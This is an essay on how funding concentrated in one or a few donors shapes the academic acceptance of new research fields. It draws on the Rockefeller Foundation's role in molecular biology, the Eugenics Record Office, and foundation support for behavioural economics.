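# Concentrated philanthropic funding and the academic legitimacy of new research fields

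## How a new field becomes accepted, and where a single large donor comes in

Most academic research draws on a mix of money from government agencies, universities, companies and charities. A few fields start with most of their money coming from one private donor or a handful of like-minded donors. The study of science and religion developed largely on grants from the investor John Templeton's foundations. AI safety research aims to prevent harm from AI systems and has historically centred on catastrophic risk from very capable ones. For years it depended mainly on donors linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. Established academics have welcomed some of these fields and shut out others, and it is not obvious how much the money influenced either outcome.

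A field here is a group of researchers who share questions, train successors and judge one another's work. Academic legitimacy is acceptance by scholars outside that group. Funding is concentrated when one donor, or a few who think alike, supplies most of a field's money, even if the field and its budget are very small. Donors who want a field to grow often pay for fellowships, centres, conferences and courses as well as research, a practice known as field-building.

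Nobody can measure acceptance directly, but five signs of it leave records:

- permanent university posts, since a department that fills one commits its budget for decades (a chair that the field's own donor endows is weaker evidence);
- doctoral students, since a student who picks the field bets several years on there being jobs in it;
- papers in general journals, whose editors can send a manuscript to referees with no stake in the field;
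- competitive public grants, where a panel ranks the field's proposals against everyone else's;
- citations by outsiders, who owe the field nothing and cite its results because they find them useful, or at least worth arguing with.

### How much research donors pay for

Philanthropy is a minor funder of American science as a whole. In 2024, nonprofit organisations supplied 9.4% of the money for basic research, which aims at new knowledge with no particular application in view. The federal government supplied 39.9%, business 34.3% and universities' own funds 13.8%. These figures are from *Discovery* (2026), by the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), the US government's statistical office for research. The total was an estimated $144.8 billion, according to NCSES's *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023*, so nonprofits supplied about $13.6 billion.

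Nonprofits paid for $1.49 billion of basic research in 1990 and $12.07 billion in 2023, about a fourfold rise after inflation, according to NCSES's *U.S. basic research expenditures, by source of funds and performing sector*. France Córdova, who heads the Science Philanthropy Alliance, a group that works to increase such giving, attributes the growth to new fortunes from technology, data and finance (Stiffman, 2023, *How a 5-minute phone call between a millennial billionaire and an economist*). The article comes from the Chronicle of Philanthropy, which takes foundation money for its coverage of philanthropy.

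The fourfold figure is rough. The series falls by a quarter between 2015 and 2016, almost certainly because the method changed. NCSES's *National Patterns of R&D Resources* (2026) explains that a new survey in 2016 replaced estimates based on one from 1996–97. NCSES also uses a model, rather than survey answers, to divide non-federal money between basic research and other kinds. Still, nonprofit funding for basic research at universities has no such break, and it grew almost as much.

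Philanthropy's share has grown less than the dollar amounts suggest. It was 6.5% in 1990 and 9% by 2000. The big change since then is that business has gained on government. NCSES's *The U.S. Science and Engineering Enterprise in a Changing World* (2026) reports that the federal share of basic research funding fell from 58% to 40% between 2000 and 2024, while the business share rose from 19% to 34%. The federal government is still the largest funder of university research and development, paying for 55% of it in the 2024 fiscal year, compared with 6% from nonprofits. A field that cannot win federal grants therefore has no access to more than half of the research money in American universities, which is one reason these grants are such an important sign of acceptance.

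The Science Philanthropy Alliance's *Science Philanthropy Indicators Report 2026* uses a broader measure and estimates that philanthropy provided $27.0 billion in 2024, or 21% of spending on basic and applied research at universities and nonprofit research organisations. The Alliance has an interest in showing that philanthropy matters, but its figure does not conflict with the official one, because it includes applied research and excludes company laboratories. The official category of nonprofit funding also misses some donor money, because income from old gifts to university endowments is counted as the universities' own funding.

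None of these totals measures how much a field depends on one donor. Ten million dollars a year is less than a thousandth of what American nonprofits spend on basic research, but it could support fifty researchers. In a field of only sixty people, a donor giving that amount would be paying for nearly all of the work.

### Who decides what counts as science

Philosophers have long tried to identify what separates science from everything else, without reaching agreement. Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, instead asked how people draw the line in practice. School administrators include chemistry in the curriculum but not alchemy, funding agencies support physicists but not psychics, and editors reject manuscripts as unscientific. Gieryn calls scientists' part in this boundary work. They try to mark some claims or people as outside science by crediting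 science with qualities that the outsiders lack.

The qualities scientists attribute to science depend on whom they want to exclude. The Victorian physicist and public lecturer John Tyndall wanted more money and authority for science. He described it as empirical and practically useful when competing with the clergy, but as theoretical and a noble end in itself when competing with engineers, who had a better claim to be practical. Gieryn does not accuse Tyndall of bad faith, since science really is all of these things. A new field therefore cannot earn acceptance by meeting one fixed standard, because its critics may choose another.

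Gieryn's example of a successful exclusion is phrenology, the doctrine that the bumps on a skull reveal the strength of a person's mental faculties. In early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, where George Combe was its leading advocate, anatomists and their allies argued that phrenologists had a religious and political mission that biased their judgement, that their theories were too vague to test, and that they appealed to the public rather than to experts. Combe failed to get the chair of logic at Edinburgh University. The Edinburgh School of Arts kept phrenologists out of its lecture halls, the Royal Society of Edinburgh rarely agreed to debate their questions, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science would not let Combe form a phrenological section.

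Gieryn's account of the affair includes no large donor, but critics can use two of the arguments in it against researchers whose income depends on a donor with a cause. Tyndall had contrasted the scientist, who wants knowledge, with the mechanic, who wants money. The anatomists said that a prior mission had corrupted the phrenologists' reasoning.

### What a movement of scholars needs

The sociologists Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, look at the same struggle from the newcomers' side. They treat new fields and schools of thought as something close to social movements, in that they are organised and contentious efforts to change what scholars work on, and with it who gets jobs and attention. Muehlhauser (2014), in *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, quotes their four propositions before interviewing Frickel about them. A movement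 is more likely to arise when high-status scholars are unhappy with the main tendencies of their discipline. It is more likely to succeed if it can get resources, which include prestige and rare data as well as grants and jobs. It also needs places where its members can spend sustained time with possible recruits. Its members have to frame their ideas in a way that connects with what people in the discipline already care about.

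Frickel told Muehlhauser that people are largely mistaken in believing that the best new ideas drive science. In his view, good ideas are necessary, but they win because their champions build networks and alliances. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation with a practical interest in the subject, published the interview. Frickel and Gross's propositions fit the cases the two had looked at, but they offered them as a starting point, not as laws.

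A donor's money affects the four conditions unequally. A donor can fund grants and jobs directly, and can pay for the places where recruitment happens, such as summer schools, graduate fellowships and research centres. It is harder to create discontent among eminent scholars, though a donor can find those who already feel it and give them staff and time. A donor with strong convictions may do damage through framing, because a proposal that excites the donor can put off a nearby physics department, and the researchers have to write for both.

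### Four channels

A dominant donor can affect a field's standing by influencing its choice of topics, its peer review, its researchers' careers and how independent it appears. These mechanisms are fairly easy to describe, but how strong each effect is in practice has to be measured.

A foundation's program officers, who find, choose and oversee grants, usually decide which topics get money. Researchers learn what the program officer likes and write proposals to suit, while people with other interests go elsewhere, so the field's agenda drifts towards the donor's without anyone ordering it. A researcher with an unpopular question can try another funder if there are many, but if the only funder declines, the question goes unfunded. The questions most at risk are those whose answers might undermine the donor's reason for giving. But a donor can also support questions that no public agency will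 fund. Stiffman reports that technology donors make this argument about risky and speculative projects. These donors can also be quick. Fast Grants, a pandemic research fund that the Stripe chief executive Patrick Collison and the economist Tyler Cowen launched in 2020, sent out its first grants in 48 hours, whereas scientists typically wait hundreds of days for an answer from the National Institutes of Health.

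Peer review depends on qualified referees who have no stake in the result. A young field has few qualified referees, and if one donor supplies most of the money, most of them are funded by that donor. They may go easy on work that reflects well on the donor, or they may simply share assumptions so thoroughly that nobody thinks to question them. Established referees can also be unfair to newcomers. Combe complained that experts could not judge phrenology dispassionately because most of them had already expressed contempt for it. He was wrong about phrenology, but other newcomers have sometimes had good grounds for the same complaint. Sympathetic reviewers can also help make an unfamiliar idea testable before hostile ones see it.

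A young field probably needs a donor most to support its researchers' careers. A researcher usually needs years of temporary support before a permanent post comes up, and a discipline that doubts the field will not provide it. Long grants help more than short ones. The Arc Institute, a biomedical research organisation that began in 2021 with $650 million in pledges from more than a dozen donors, funds its scientists for eight years at a time and lets them change direction. The danger for a small field is that donor funding creates a separate labour market. Researchers who start out in donor-funded institutes may publish mainly for their colleagues there and get references from other grantees, and then look weak to a university hiring committee that recognises none of the names. They also know that a quarrel with the donor could end their careers, because nobody else is hiring.

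Perceived independence is outsiders' belief that a researcher would publish a result the funder dislikes. Readers can seldom check how a result came about, so they judge it partly by who funded it. An honest finding that pleases the funder therefore loses some credibility, even if the funder never interfered. Private money can also raise perceived independence if it frees a researcher from a company or government with a stake in the answer, or if the foundation is known for leaving researchers alone. Some donors try regranting, in which they give the money to an intermediary that chooses the final recipients. This puts some distance between donor and researcher, though not much if the intermediary's staff share the donor's views.

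These effects can work against each other. A donor who pays for thirty fellowships may solve a field's recruitment problem but make every paper the fellows write easier to dismiss.

### Why cause is hard to establish

If a field has university chairs and a steady presence in general journals fifteen years after gaining a large donor, the donor may or may not have caused that success. Program officers look for fields that are about to take off, and a shrewd one will pick several that would have succeeded anyway. Some donors instead seek out subjects that public agencies have refused, so they will often fund fields that fail for other reasons. The best comparison would be with fields that a donor nearly funded, but foundations have little reason to publish lists of them.

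Failed fields are also hard to find, because they leave behind some grant reports, while a successful field has professors with the time and motive to write its history and a funder who may be glad to pay for it. Anyone who studies only successful fields and notices that many had a generous early patron will overestimate how much patrons matter. Frickel and Gross drew on negative cases as well as positive ones, which reduces this bias. Frickel has since said that single case studies by design do not yield general knowledge, and has called for explicit comparisons across disciplines and countries. Donors who set out to reform science have not done much better at finding out what works. Brian Nosek, who runs the Center for Open Science, told Stiffman that many such efforts began with good ideas and good intentions "but without good evidence" to show whether they had succeeded.

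The critics may also simply have been right. The philosopher William Hamilton tested Combe's claim that the cerebellum, which Combe thought controlled sexual activity, is larger in men than in women, and found the opposite. Combe replied that phrenology was an "estimative" science, not an exact one. Gieryn explains the exclusion of phrenology mainly by the anatomists' interests, because phrenologists threatened their authority as experts, the division of labour within the university, and a useful truce with the Church. Those interests were real, but phrenology was also false, and we can't tell which mattered more from a list of the institutions that turned Combe away.

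When academics reject a donor-funded field, it is unclear whether they object to the evidence or to the donor. Their public criticisms help somewhat, but people who dislike a funder can usually find an error in the evidence to point to. It is more informative to see how the same claims fare when someone else pays for the work, or after the donor has left.

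## Molecular biology and eugenics: two fields built on foundation money, 1910–1959

Before the Second World War, large private foundations were the main patrons of academic science in the United States. According to Kohler's *The Management of Science* (1976), a history drawn from the Rockefeller Foundation's archives, government and industry spent more on research, but mostly in their own laboratories. The Rockefeller Foundation used its position in the 1930s to bring physics and chemistry into biology, and withdrew in the early 1950s as governments took over the funding. The Harriman family and then the Carnegie Institution of Washington paid for a centre for eugenics, the attempt to improve human heredity by controlling who has children. The centre had eminent scientific supporters when it opened in 1910 but few by the time it closed in 1939.

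### Warren Weaver's project grants

For most of the 1920s the Rockefeller boards avoided choosing research projects. They spent $45 million on the natural and medical sciences between 1913 and 1933, nearly all of it on buildings and endowments, mostly at a few strong institutions. Committees of the National Research Council, a body of leading scientists, chose who received the boards' fellowships. This suited the trustees, who dreaded accusations that a rich family was dictating the course of science. But American universities grew so fast in the 1920s that the foundation could no longer influence all of them with a fixed endowment. In 1928 Raymond Fosdick, John D. Rockefeller's chief counsel, merged the boards into one foundation whose officers would concentrate on research and decide what to support.

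Warren Weaver, a mathematician and physicist from the University of Wisconsin, took over the natural sciences division in 1932. He had no training in biology, and he had thought quantum mechanics a passing fad. He believed that the long-term future of physical science lay in studying living things, but his first plan covered most of the natural sciences, including the earth, the atmosphere and the structure of matter. Max Mason, the foundation's president and a former colleague of Weaver's, cut almost everything except the mathematics, physics and chemistry of "vital processes". The trustees ended the few remaining grants in earth science in 1934. The Depression had reduced the foundation's income, so the growth of this "quantitative biology" left less money for everything else the division might have supported.

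Weaver had hoped to combine fellowships, small grants to individuals and block grants to universities. Because money was short, he settled on a medium-sized project grant of about $6,700 a year, usually for three years. A typical grant funded physical scientists and biologists working together to apply a new technique to a biological problem, while their university covered the overheads. Weaver could choose each project himself and often discreetly influence its design. By the end of 1934 he had picked 39 projects, of which 16 were in biochemistry and biophysics, 10 in physiology and embryology, seven in endocrinology and nutrition, and six in genetics.

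Many of the grants paid for instruments and for people who could use them. Harold Urey and a group of Columbia biologists and biochemists studied the biological effects of heavy water. Niels Bohr, George von Hevesy and August Krogh used radioactive isotopes in physiology. Theodor Svedberg developed the ultracentrifuge, which separates large molecules by spinning them at high speed, to study proteins. Foundation money paid for several of the first ultracentrifuges in the United States. According to History of Information's *Warren Weaver Coins the Term "Molecular Biology"*, the chemist Linus Pauling received grants in 1938 to study the structure of haemoglobin at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). Robert Sinsheimer, a former head of biology at Caltech, recalled in the institute's magazine, *Engineering & Science*, in 1993 that Pauling's structural work eventually led to the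 first correct models of protein molecules and the first molecular description of a genetic disease.

The foundation appropriated about $2.9 million for the natural sciences in 1938, out of some $15.1 million for all its programmes, according to the history blog entry *1938* (2013). Another entry on the same blog, *1939* (2013), lists research grants of between $11,000 and $24,000 for subjects such as molecular spectra and fat metabolism, and $241,956 for the National Research Council, partly for fellowships. In the foundation's annual report for 1938, Weaver described some of the work as "a relatively new field, which may be called molecular biology" (quoted in Today in Science History, *Warren Weaver Quotes*).

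Most grantees worked in established university departments, and some were already famous. Krogh, Bohr and Svedberg had won Nobel Prizes in the 1920s. Weaver therefore had little need to create jobs or win respect for unknown people. In 1938 he judged biophysics "an orphan subject" because able young physicists saw little chance of a permanent job in it. Fixing this would have meant endowing chairs, building laboratories and recruiting students, which the foundation was unwilling to do. His programme built a field only in a limited sense, since it changed what people in existing disciplines did and left the universities to employ them.

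The Rockefeller programme could still be hard on those disciplines. Weaver thought outsiders were doing the best work in biochemistry, so he gave most of the biochemistry and biophysics grants to chemists, physicists, physiologists and others. The older leaders of American biochemistry were conspicuously absent from the recipients. By the late 1930s a new generation of biochemists, many of them from the programme, knew how to use isotopes and the ultracentrifuge.

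### Objections to a planned biology

Kohler describes Weaver as a "manager of science" who set priorities for a large area of research, looked for its weak points and found scientists to work on them. In the 1930s this role was new enough to alarm people inside the Rockefeller organisation. Later program officers, such as Eric Wanner in behavioural economics, also took an active part in shaping a field.

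In 1934 Fosdick asked a group of scientists to assess the programme and made Simon Flexner, director of the Rockefeller Institute for Medical Research, its chairman. Flexner objected that a plan would close off some areas and tempt scientists into others with grants. He thought some projects had won support because they fitted the foundation's scheme, whether or not they were feasible. He also found it odd that mathematicians and physicists should dominate biological research, and complained that the officers were completely "sold" on their own programme. Henry Dakin, who ran a private laboratory, wanted less planning and "more scientific opportunism".

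Fosdick thought the foundation had settled the question of planning in 1928, and he let the programme continue. But he acknowledged the danger, telling the trustees that a foundation's money gave it "power to establish trends and styles of intellectual endeavour", and that whenever it announced an interest in a subject, many institutions would become enthusiastic about it. He had already warned Weaver privately about "bizarre" and "esoteric" projects.

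The critics were right about some details. Weaver's programme paid for research on mitogenetic radiation, ultraviolet rays that dividing cells supposedly gave off. Many laboratories looked for it without finding firm evidence, and biologists had abandoned the idea by the end of the 1930s. David Edsall, the dean of Harvard Medical School and a trustee, made a better forecast than Weaver or Flexner. He supported applying physics and chemistry to biology, but saw no sign that large sums would bring quick results. He expected knowledge to accumulate slowly and to matter greatly in a few decades.

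Weaver moved away from the most fashionable topics. In 1937 Fosdick, by then president, gave sex research and endocrinology to the medical division, and Weaver asked to expand into organic and physical chemistry. A second panel of experts approved his programme enthusiastically in 1938, although Kohler notes that Weaver had guided the panel smoothly.

### Whether the foundation created the discipline

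The Rockefeller Foundation credits Weaver's grants and his work in bringing researchers together with launching molecular biology. The Rockefeller Archive Center, in a history written for the foundation's centenary exhibition, says a little more cautiously that the foundation "set the stage". Both have an obvious interest in the story, but the programme's record was remarkable. The Linda Hall Library counts 18 Nobel laureates in this generation of molecular biologists, 17 of them with Rockefeller support, while another count gives 15 of 18. Weaver noted that support had begun on average more than 19 years before the prize.

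The long interval makes it hard to dismiss Weaver as someone who only backed established winners. But it doesn't show what the laureates would have done without him, since good scientists at good universities were the most likely to find money elsewhere. Weaver himself wrote in 1936 that a considerable part of the grants had added to the quantity of research without significantly changing its nature. He thought the programme's real success lay in a smaller number of projects, including Pauling's, that would not otherwise have happened, and that this success was still mostly potential.

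In 1982 the historian Pnina Abir-Am attacked the view that the Rockefeller Foundation's policies had been central to the emergence of molecular biology. García Deister (2011) summarises her argument and the quarrel that followed in *La centralidad de la Fundación Rockefeller en el desarrollo de la biología*. Abir-Am accepted that the foundation was one of the field's steadiest funders in its early decades, and that it sped up the adoption of physical techniques in biology. But she argued that a discipline also needs its own identity and a new distribution of authority between physicists and biologists, and that the foundation's contribution to these was more apparent than real. She described the programme as physics colonising biology, with grants for well-chosen scientists who could apply the physicists' tools and make rapid progress.

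Four historians, Edward Yoxen, John Fuerst, Ditta Bartels and Robert Olby, published replies in 1984. Fuerst argued that physics had supplied techniques and also helped define which problems counted as molecular biology. Yoxen had earlier described the foundation as selecting problems, experimental systems and methods, and coordinating the results, in order to change what biologists would accept as an explanation. If either is right, the foundation influenced the field's ideas as well as its equipment. Abir-Am answered that they had mistaken the foundation's philosophical leanings for its funding policy. Weaver certainly believed that physics and chemistry would reform biology, but that belief did not necessarily shape the research each grant paid for.

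García Deister thinks Abir-Am should have gone further and questioned whether the foundation was funding a fixed list of fundamental problems. Her example is the operon, François Jacob and Jacques Monod's 1961 model of how bacteria switch groups of genes on and off. Historians often present it as the solution to one of those problems, which makes it easy to assume that the foundation's plans in the 1930s already aimed at the field's later successes.

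The idea that physicists colonised biology fits some projects badly, because the physicists could not simply take over. At Utrecht and Delft, the physicist Leonard Ornstein and the microbiologist Albert Kluyver set up a joint group with foundation money in the mid-1930s. Each side struggled with the other's subject at first, but they came to work well together, and the foundation supported the group until 1957. Comparable projects in the United States ran into trouble when they lacked an active biologist.

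Abir-Am's distinction between methods and a discipline still helps date the field's acceptance. In 1938 molecular biology was a heading in a funder's report. The *Journal of Molecular Biology* began publication in 1959. The Pasteur Institute in Paris made Jacob head of a new department of cellular genetics in 1960, and Britain's Medical Research Council opened its Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge in 1962. The Council, a public body, had funded the laboratory's predecessor, a Cambridge research unit, since 1947.

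By then the Rockefeller Foundation was no longer in charge. It had ended its experimental biology programme in 1951, after wartime advances encouraged government and industry to fund the work on a larger scale and Weaver urged the foundation to move to agriculture. Abir-Am (2010), in *The Rockefeller Foundation and the Post-WW2 Transnational Ecology of Science Policy*, describes the foundation's shift from "solitary splendor" between the wars to a "me too" agenda in the 1950s. Kohler observes that the new public agencies, such as the National Institutes of Health, were much larger and used peer review, which left less to any one official's judgement. Molecular biologists could therefore win support from people who had no obligation to Weaver, and their field kept growing after its first large donor left.

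### The charge of social control

In *The Molecular Vision of Life* (1993), a book about Caltech and the foundation, the historian Lily Kay argued that the programme served an agenda of social control. She also argued that eugenic goals played a significant part in the programme's design, and that it defined life from the start in terms of what engineers might do to it. The foundation had called its joint work in the natural, medical and social sciences a "science of man". Mason described the aim as "control through understanding", a phrase that *The Meaning of Life*, a 2017 CounterPunch opinion article, quotes from Kay's book.

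Sinsheimer reviewed Kay's book with some anger. He had known Pauling and several of the other scientists, and found the suggestion that anyone had manipulated them close to ludicrous. He pointed out that Kay admitted no written record tied Pauling to the foundation's social goals in the 1930s.

Kay (1993) replied that Sinsheimer had misread her. She said she had not alleged a hidden plot, because the trustees and officers stated their interest in social control openly in documents that she quoted. She also denied that the scientists were pawns, since they "used" the foundation as much as it used them and often told its officers how to plan. She called the result a coproduction of knowledge by patrons and researchers who shared an outlook. Sinsheimer still disagreed, and argued in a second piece in Engineering & Science that molecular biology emerged when the tools for it became available,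 such as X-ray diffraction, isotopes, ultracentrifuges and spectrophotometers.

That list weakens his case, since Weaver's grants had helped build some of those tools and bring others into biology. Sinsheimer had also spent his career in the field he was defending. The archives support Kay on the foundation's intentions. In a 1934 report to the trustees, Weaver asked whether genetics might let people "hope to breed, in the future, superior men", and whether science could "rationalize human behavior". But he was addressing trustees who wanted social relevance during the Depression, and one of them would have preferred to spend much of the money on studying crime. Kohler thinks the association with psychiatry and behaviour protected a vulnerable programme in basic science. The later shift towards chemistry suggests that the social agenda mattered more in getting the programme approved than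 in deciding what its grantees did in the laboratory.

### The Eugenics Record Office

The biologist Charles Davenport opened the Eugenics Record Office at Cold Spring Harbor, New York, in 1910 in the hope of breeding superior people. The money came from Mary Harriman, the widow of the railway magnate E. H. Harriman. By 1918 the Carnegie Institution, which already paid for Davenport's research station nearby, had taken over the office. Its staff trained field workers to interview families and compile pedigrees, from which they hoped to learn how traits such as feeble-mindedness, criminality and musical talent passed from parents to children.

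The office began with better scientific connections than most new fields have. Alexander Graham Bell chaired its scientific board, which also included William Welch, perhaps the most influential figure in American medicine. Davenport was elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1912. Harry Laughlin, who ran the office day to day, wrote a model law for compulsory sterilisation and served as an expert adviser to the congressional committee behind the Immigration Act of 1924.

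Geneticists had begun to distance themselves from eugenics well before then. In 1915 Thomas Hunt Morgan, whose experiments with fruit flies made him the leading American geneticist, withdrew from a breeders' association involved in eugenics because he objected to its reckless claims. He later founded the biology division at Caltech that Weaver supported. In the 1920s the zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings re-examined Laughlin's statistics on immigrants and found that they did not support the restrictions Laughlin wanted. The Carnegie Institution continued to fund the office despite these criticisms.

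In 1935 the Carnegie Institution sent a committee of scientists to Cold Spring Harbor to review the Eugenics Record Office. They found its huge collection of records unsatisfactory for studying human genetics. Many of the recorded traits, such as loyalty and self-respect, could not be measured reliably, and much of the information came from relatives' opinions. The committee also advised the office to stop campaigning for sterilisation and immigration restriction. L. C. Dunn, a geneticist who took part, wrote to the institution's president that many geneticists no longer believed that disinterested scientific motives always guided eugenic research.

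None of this required new experiments. The institution's own staff could have asked whether the records were any good at almost any time in the previous 17 years, but the people best placed to do so were Davenport and Laughlin. Davenport had founded the office and was the director responsible for it until he retired in 1934, and Laughlin's job depended on it. The office also trained its own field workers, kept its own files and published its own periodical, *Eugenical News*, so its work could continue without the approval of a university department or an independent referee. The visitors' careers did not depend on the files, and they could judge the records by what human genetics needed. Their standing as scientists also made their verdict hard to dismiss as political.

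Weaver's grantees faced that kind of scrutiny more routinely, because they worked among colleagues whom the foundation did not employ. However, funding arrangements cannot fully explain the difference in outcome. Eugenicists had made strong claims about the inheritance of complex behaviour on very poor evidence, and by 1935 Nazi Germany was giving American scientists another reason to distance themselves from eugenics.

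The office did not close immediately after the damning review. Laughlin stayed on and kept campaigning, and in 1936 he accepted an honorary degree from the University of Heidelberg, then under Nazi control. The engineer Vannevar Bush became president of the Carnegie Institution in 1939 and pressed Laughlin to retire. The office closed at the end of that year, but several American states continued sterilising people under eugenic laws into the 1970s.

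## Behavioral economics and law and economics: donors who aimed at the mainstream, 1970s–2000s

The Eugenics Record Office had worked largely outside the universities. From the 1970s, donors to two new American fields instead tried to get their researchers into leading departments and journals. Behavioural economics uses psychology to explain economic decisions, while law and economics uses economic reasoning to analyse legal rules. Both were part of the mainstream within about thirty years. The Sloan and Russell Sage foundations, which supported behavioural economics, had little to gain from any particular finding. The John M. Olin Foundation, the leading backer of law and economics, wanted less government intervention in the economy, and critics have accused it of buying an ideology.

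### Eric Wanner's programme

In the 1970s the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky documented the mental shortcuts people use to judge probabilities and the systematic errors that result. In their prospect theory, published in the economics journal *Econometrica* in 1979, they proposed that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. In standard theory, people consistently maximise their utility, a measure of how much they value each outcome.

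Eric Wanner had a doctorate in psychology and edited Harvard University Press's cognitive science series, whose advisory board included Kahneman and Tversky. In 1982 he became a program officer at the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, where he hoped to bring psychologists and economists together. According to the blog of the Russell Sage Foundation, which Wanner later ran, he put the idea to Kahneman and Tversky over a beer at a conference in Rochester. Kahneman replied that nobody could honestly spend a lot of money on such a project. He advised Wanner to fund "economists who were willing to be influenced" rather than psychologists who hoped to change economics.

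This was good advice for anyone seeking economists' acceptance. Economists control hiring in economics departments and refereeing at economics journals, so a psychologist with a grant could do little to change what they took seriously. In 1983 Sloan's first grant in the area paid for Richard Thaler, a young economist who had collected anecdotes about people violating economic theory, to spend a sabbatical year with Kahneman in Vancouver. (Kahneman later remembered it as a Russell Sage grant.) Thaler said that behavioural economics "really crystallized" in his mind there. Kahneman, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2002, has said that Thaler and the young economists around him did most of the work of integrating the two subjects. Bhidé quotes this tribute in *Richard Thaler & Co.*, a chapter of his book *Uncertainty and Enterprise*, and argues that psychologists could not have built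 a community that mainstream economists would accept.

In 1985 Kahneman, Thaler and Wanner decided to concentrate on finance. Economists often regarded financial markets as the most efficient markets, and therefore the least likely to show psychological effects. If Thaler could find such effects in share prices, his opponents would struggle to dismiss them elsewhere. Finance also suited behavioural researchers because believers in rational markets had already assembled large databases of prices and built models of rational prices. The researchers could use both to look for exceptions, without relying on questionnaires about hypothetical choices.

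### Winning over economists

The two sides met in June 1986 at a University of Chicago conference on the behavioural foundations of economic theory. It went badly for Wanner's group. Wanner later recalled that the finance economists, including Merton Miller, were "out to kill them", and that some of the papers were attempts to laugh behavioural finance out of existence.

The *Journal of Business* devoted a special issue to the debate, which prompted Thaler to start a column called "Anomalies" in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, according to Svorenčík and Truc's *A History of Behavioral Economics and its applications* (2022). They wrote the draft for a National Academies committee that Sloan partly funded. Thaler's first series, 14 columns published between 1987 and 1991, showed ordinary economists cases that standard theory could not easily explain.

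Behavioural economists had been arguing about how to approach the mainstream for some time. A 1984 survey in the *Journal of Behavioral Economics* addressed whether they should use the label, whether they should "chip away" at mainstream economics or add to it, and whether they needed specialist journals. Kahneman, Tversky and Thaler mostly chose the leading general journals, and Kahneman and Thaler never published in the *Journal of Behavioral Economics*. General journals were harder to get into, but acceptance there counted for more with other economists.

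One of the psychologists' central findings had also survived a test by sceptics before Wanner gave out any money, so that result could not be attributed to the Sloan Foundation. In a preference reversal, someone chooses one bet over another but then puts a higher price on the bet they turned down. In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott, of the California Institute of Technology, tried to eliminate the effect. They considered 13 possible explanations, including that the subjects had no money at stake and that the experimenters had been psychologists, who had a reputation for deceiving their subjects. Grether and Plott ran the experiment as economists and paid people according to their choices, but the reversals persisted.

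Wanner moved to Russell Sage as president in 1986 and continued to support the field. In 1991 the foundation began paying for workshops on behavioural finance at the National Bureau of Economic Research, a prestigious network of mainstream economists. Thaler and Robert Shiller of Yale ran the first one. Bhidé, who went regularly in the 1990s, remembers small meeting rooms with a few highly engaged participants, including Andrei Shleifer, already a rising star in conventional economics. Top journals later published many of the papers, and the workshops eventually filled large conference halls.

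### A small budget and a partial exit

Sloan withdrew from the programme in 1989. In 1992 Wanner asked reviewers and participants to assess what it had achieved. The reviewers agreed that the field had moved beyond collecting anomalies and developed a small set of hypotheses to explain them. Russell Sage's trustees then closed the original programme and sharply reduced the annual funding. They wanted the field to turn towards social problems, and set up the Behavioral Economics Roundtable to let researchers choose the problems and develop policy applications as they saw fit.

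Russell Sage therefore narrowed its support but did not end it. In 1994 it started a two-week summer camp, another of Kahneman's ideas, for about 30 advanced graduate students and junior faculty at a time. Few universities then taught behavioural economics. Attendees included David Laibson and Sendhil Mullainathan, who both became Harvard professors, and Terrance Odean of Berkeley. The National Academies' *Behavioral Economics* (2023) names both this training and research with real-world data as reasons for the field's success.

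Russell Sage spent $8.3 million on behavioural economics between 1986 and about 2011, roughly $330,000 a year. Colin Camerer, an economist at Caltech, has called this, dollar for dollar, the best investment in social science that any foundation ever made, though he had been in the programme as a young researcher and was not a neutral judge. The historian Floris Heukelom concludes in *A Sense of Mission* (2012) that the programme's resources were relatively modest, and that it mattered mainly because Wanner managed it carefully and gave a small group of collaborators a shared purpose. The budget could be small partly because universities already employed the senior people. The foundations paid for sabbaticals, meetings and training, but not for most of the salaries.

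The usual signs of acceptance came later. The *Journal of Economic Literature* gave behavioural economics its own subject code in 2008, and Thaler won the Nobel prize in 2017. Universities in Zurich, Amsterdam, Bonn and elsewhere set up research centres and graduate programmes. Before 2010 the US National Institutes of Health had funded no grants that mentioned a "nudge", the field's term for a gentle change in how a choice is presented. By 2019 it had awarded $15 million to such projects. In 2022, however, Maier and colleagues reported no evidence that nudges worked after correcting for journals' preference for positive results. That year George Loewenstein, another early member of Wanner's programme, and Nick Chater called the effects of such interventions "disappointingly modest" and argued that they distracted from larger reforms.

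### The behavioural economics that lost

Other people had been calling their work behavioural economics for decades. George Katona, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, was using the term by 1947. He surveyed and interviewed consumers, investors and business owners to find out how their attitudes and expectations affected the economy. At Carnegie Mellon, Herbert Simon studied decisions inside firms. He argued that people have limited knowledge and ability to calculate, so they look for an option that is good enough instead of maximising.

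In 1984 Sloan planned to fund Simon's approach as well as Kahneman and Tversky's, but within a year Kahneman and Tversky's had taken over. The foundation also paid for the first annual conference of a broader group, the Society for the Advancement of Behavioral Economics, whose members included Europeans, sociologically minded economists and followers of Katona and Simon. The society went dormant in 1988. When others revived it in 1992, none of the well-known economists from Wanner's programme took part. Svorenčík and Truc describe Wanner's Roundtable as the main promoter of behavioural economics after the original programme ended, and as a gatekeeper. Its influence declined as more research groups took up the subject, especially in Europe. By then, behavioural economists rarely cited anything older than Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper. The economist Peter Earl has written that a cynic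 might think someone had "airbrushed" the earlier work from history.

Historians disagree about why the newer approach won. Earl and Peng credit its publishing strategy, which let it avoid the stigma of earlier attempts to overthrow economics. Heukelom and Esther-Mirjam Sent point to its content. Kahneman, Tversky and Thaler said that people fail to choose rationally, but they kept the rational model as the standard for how people ought to choose, and their alternatives still used utility functions. Katona rejected such models, and the economist James Tobin thought this was what put his fellow economists off. Sent adds that the newcomers had better timing. Simon had attacked economics when economists were confident in its foundations, but by the 1980s several of its central research programmes were in trouble and economists were becoming more interested in experiments and data.

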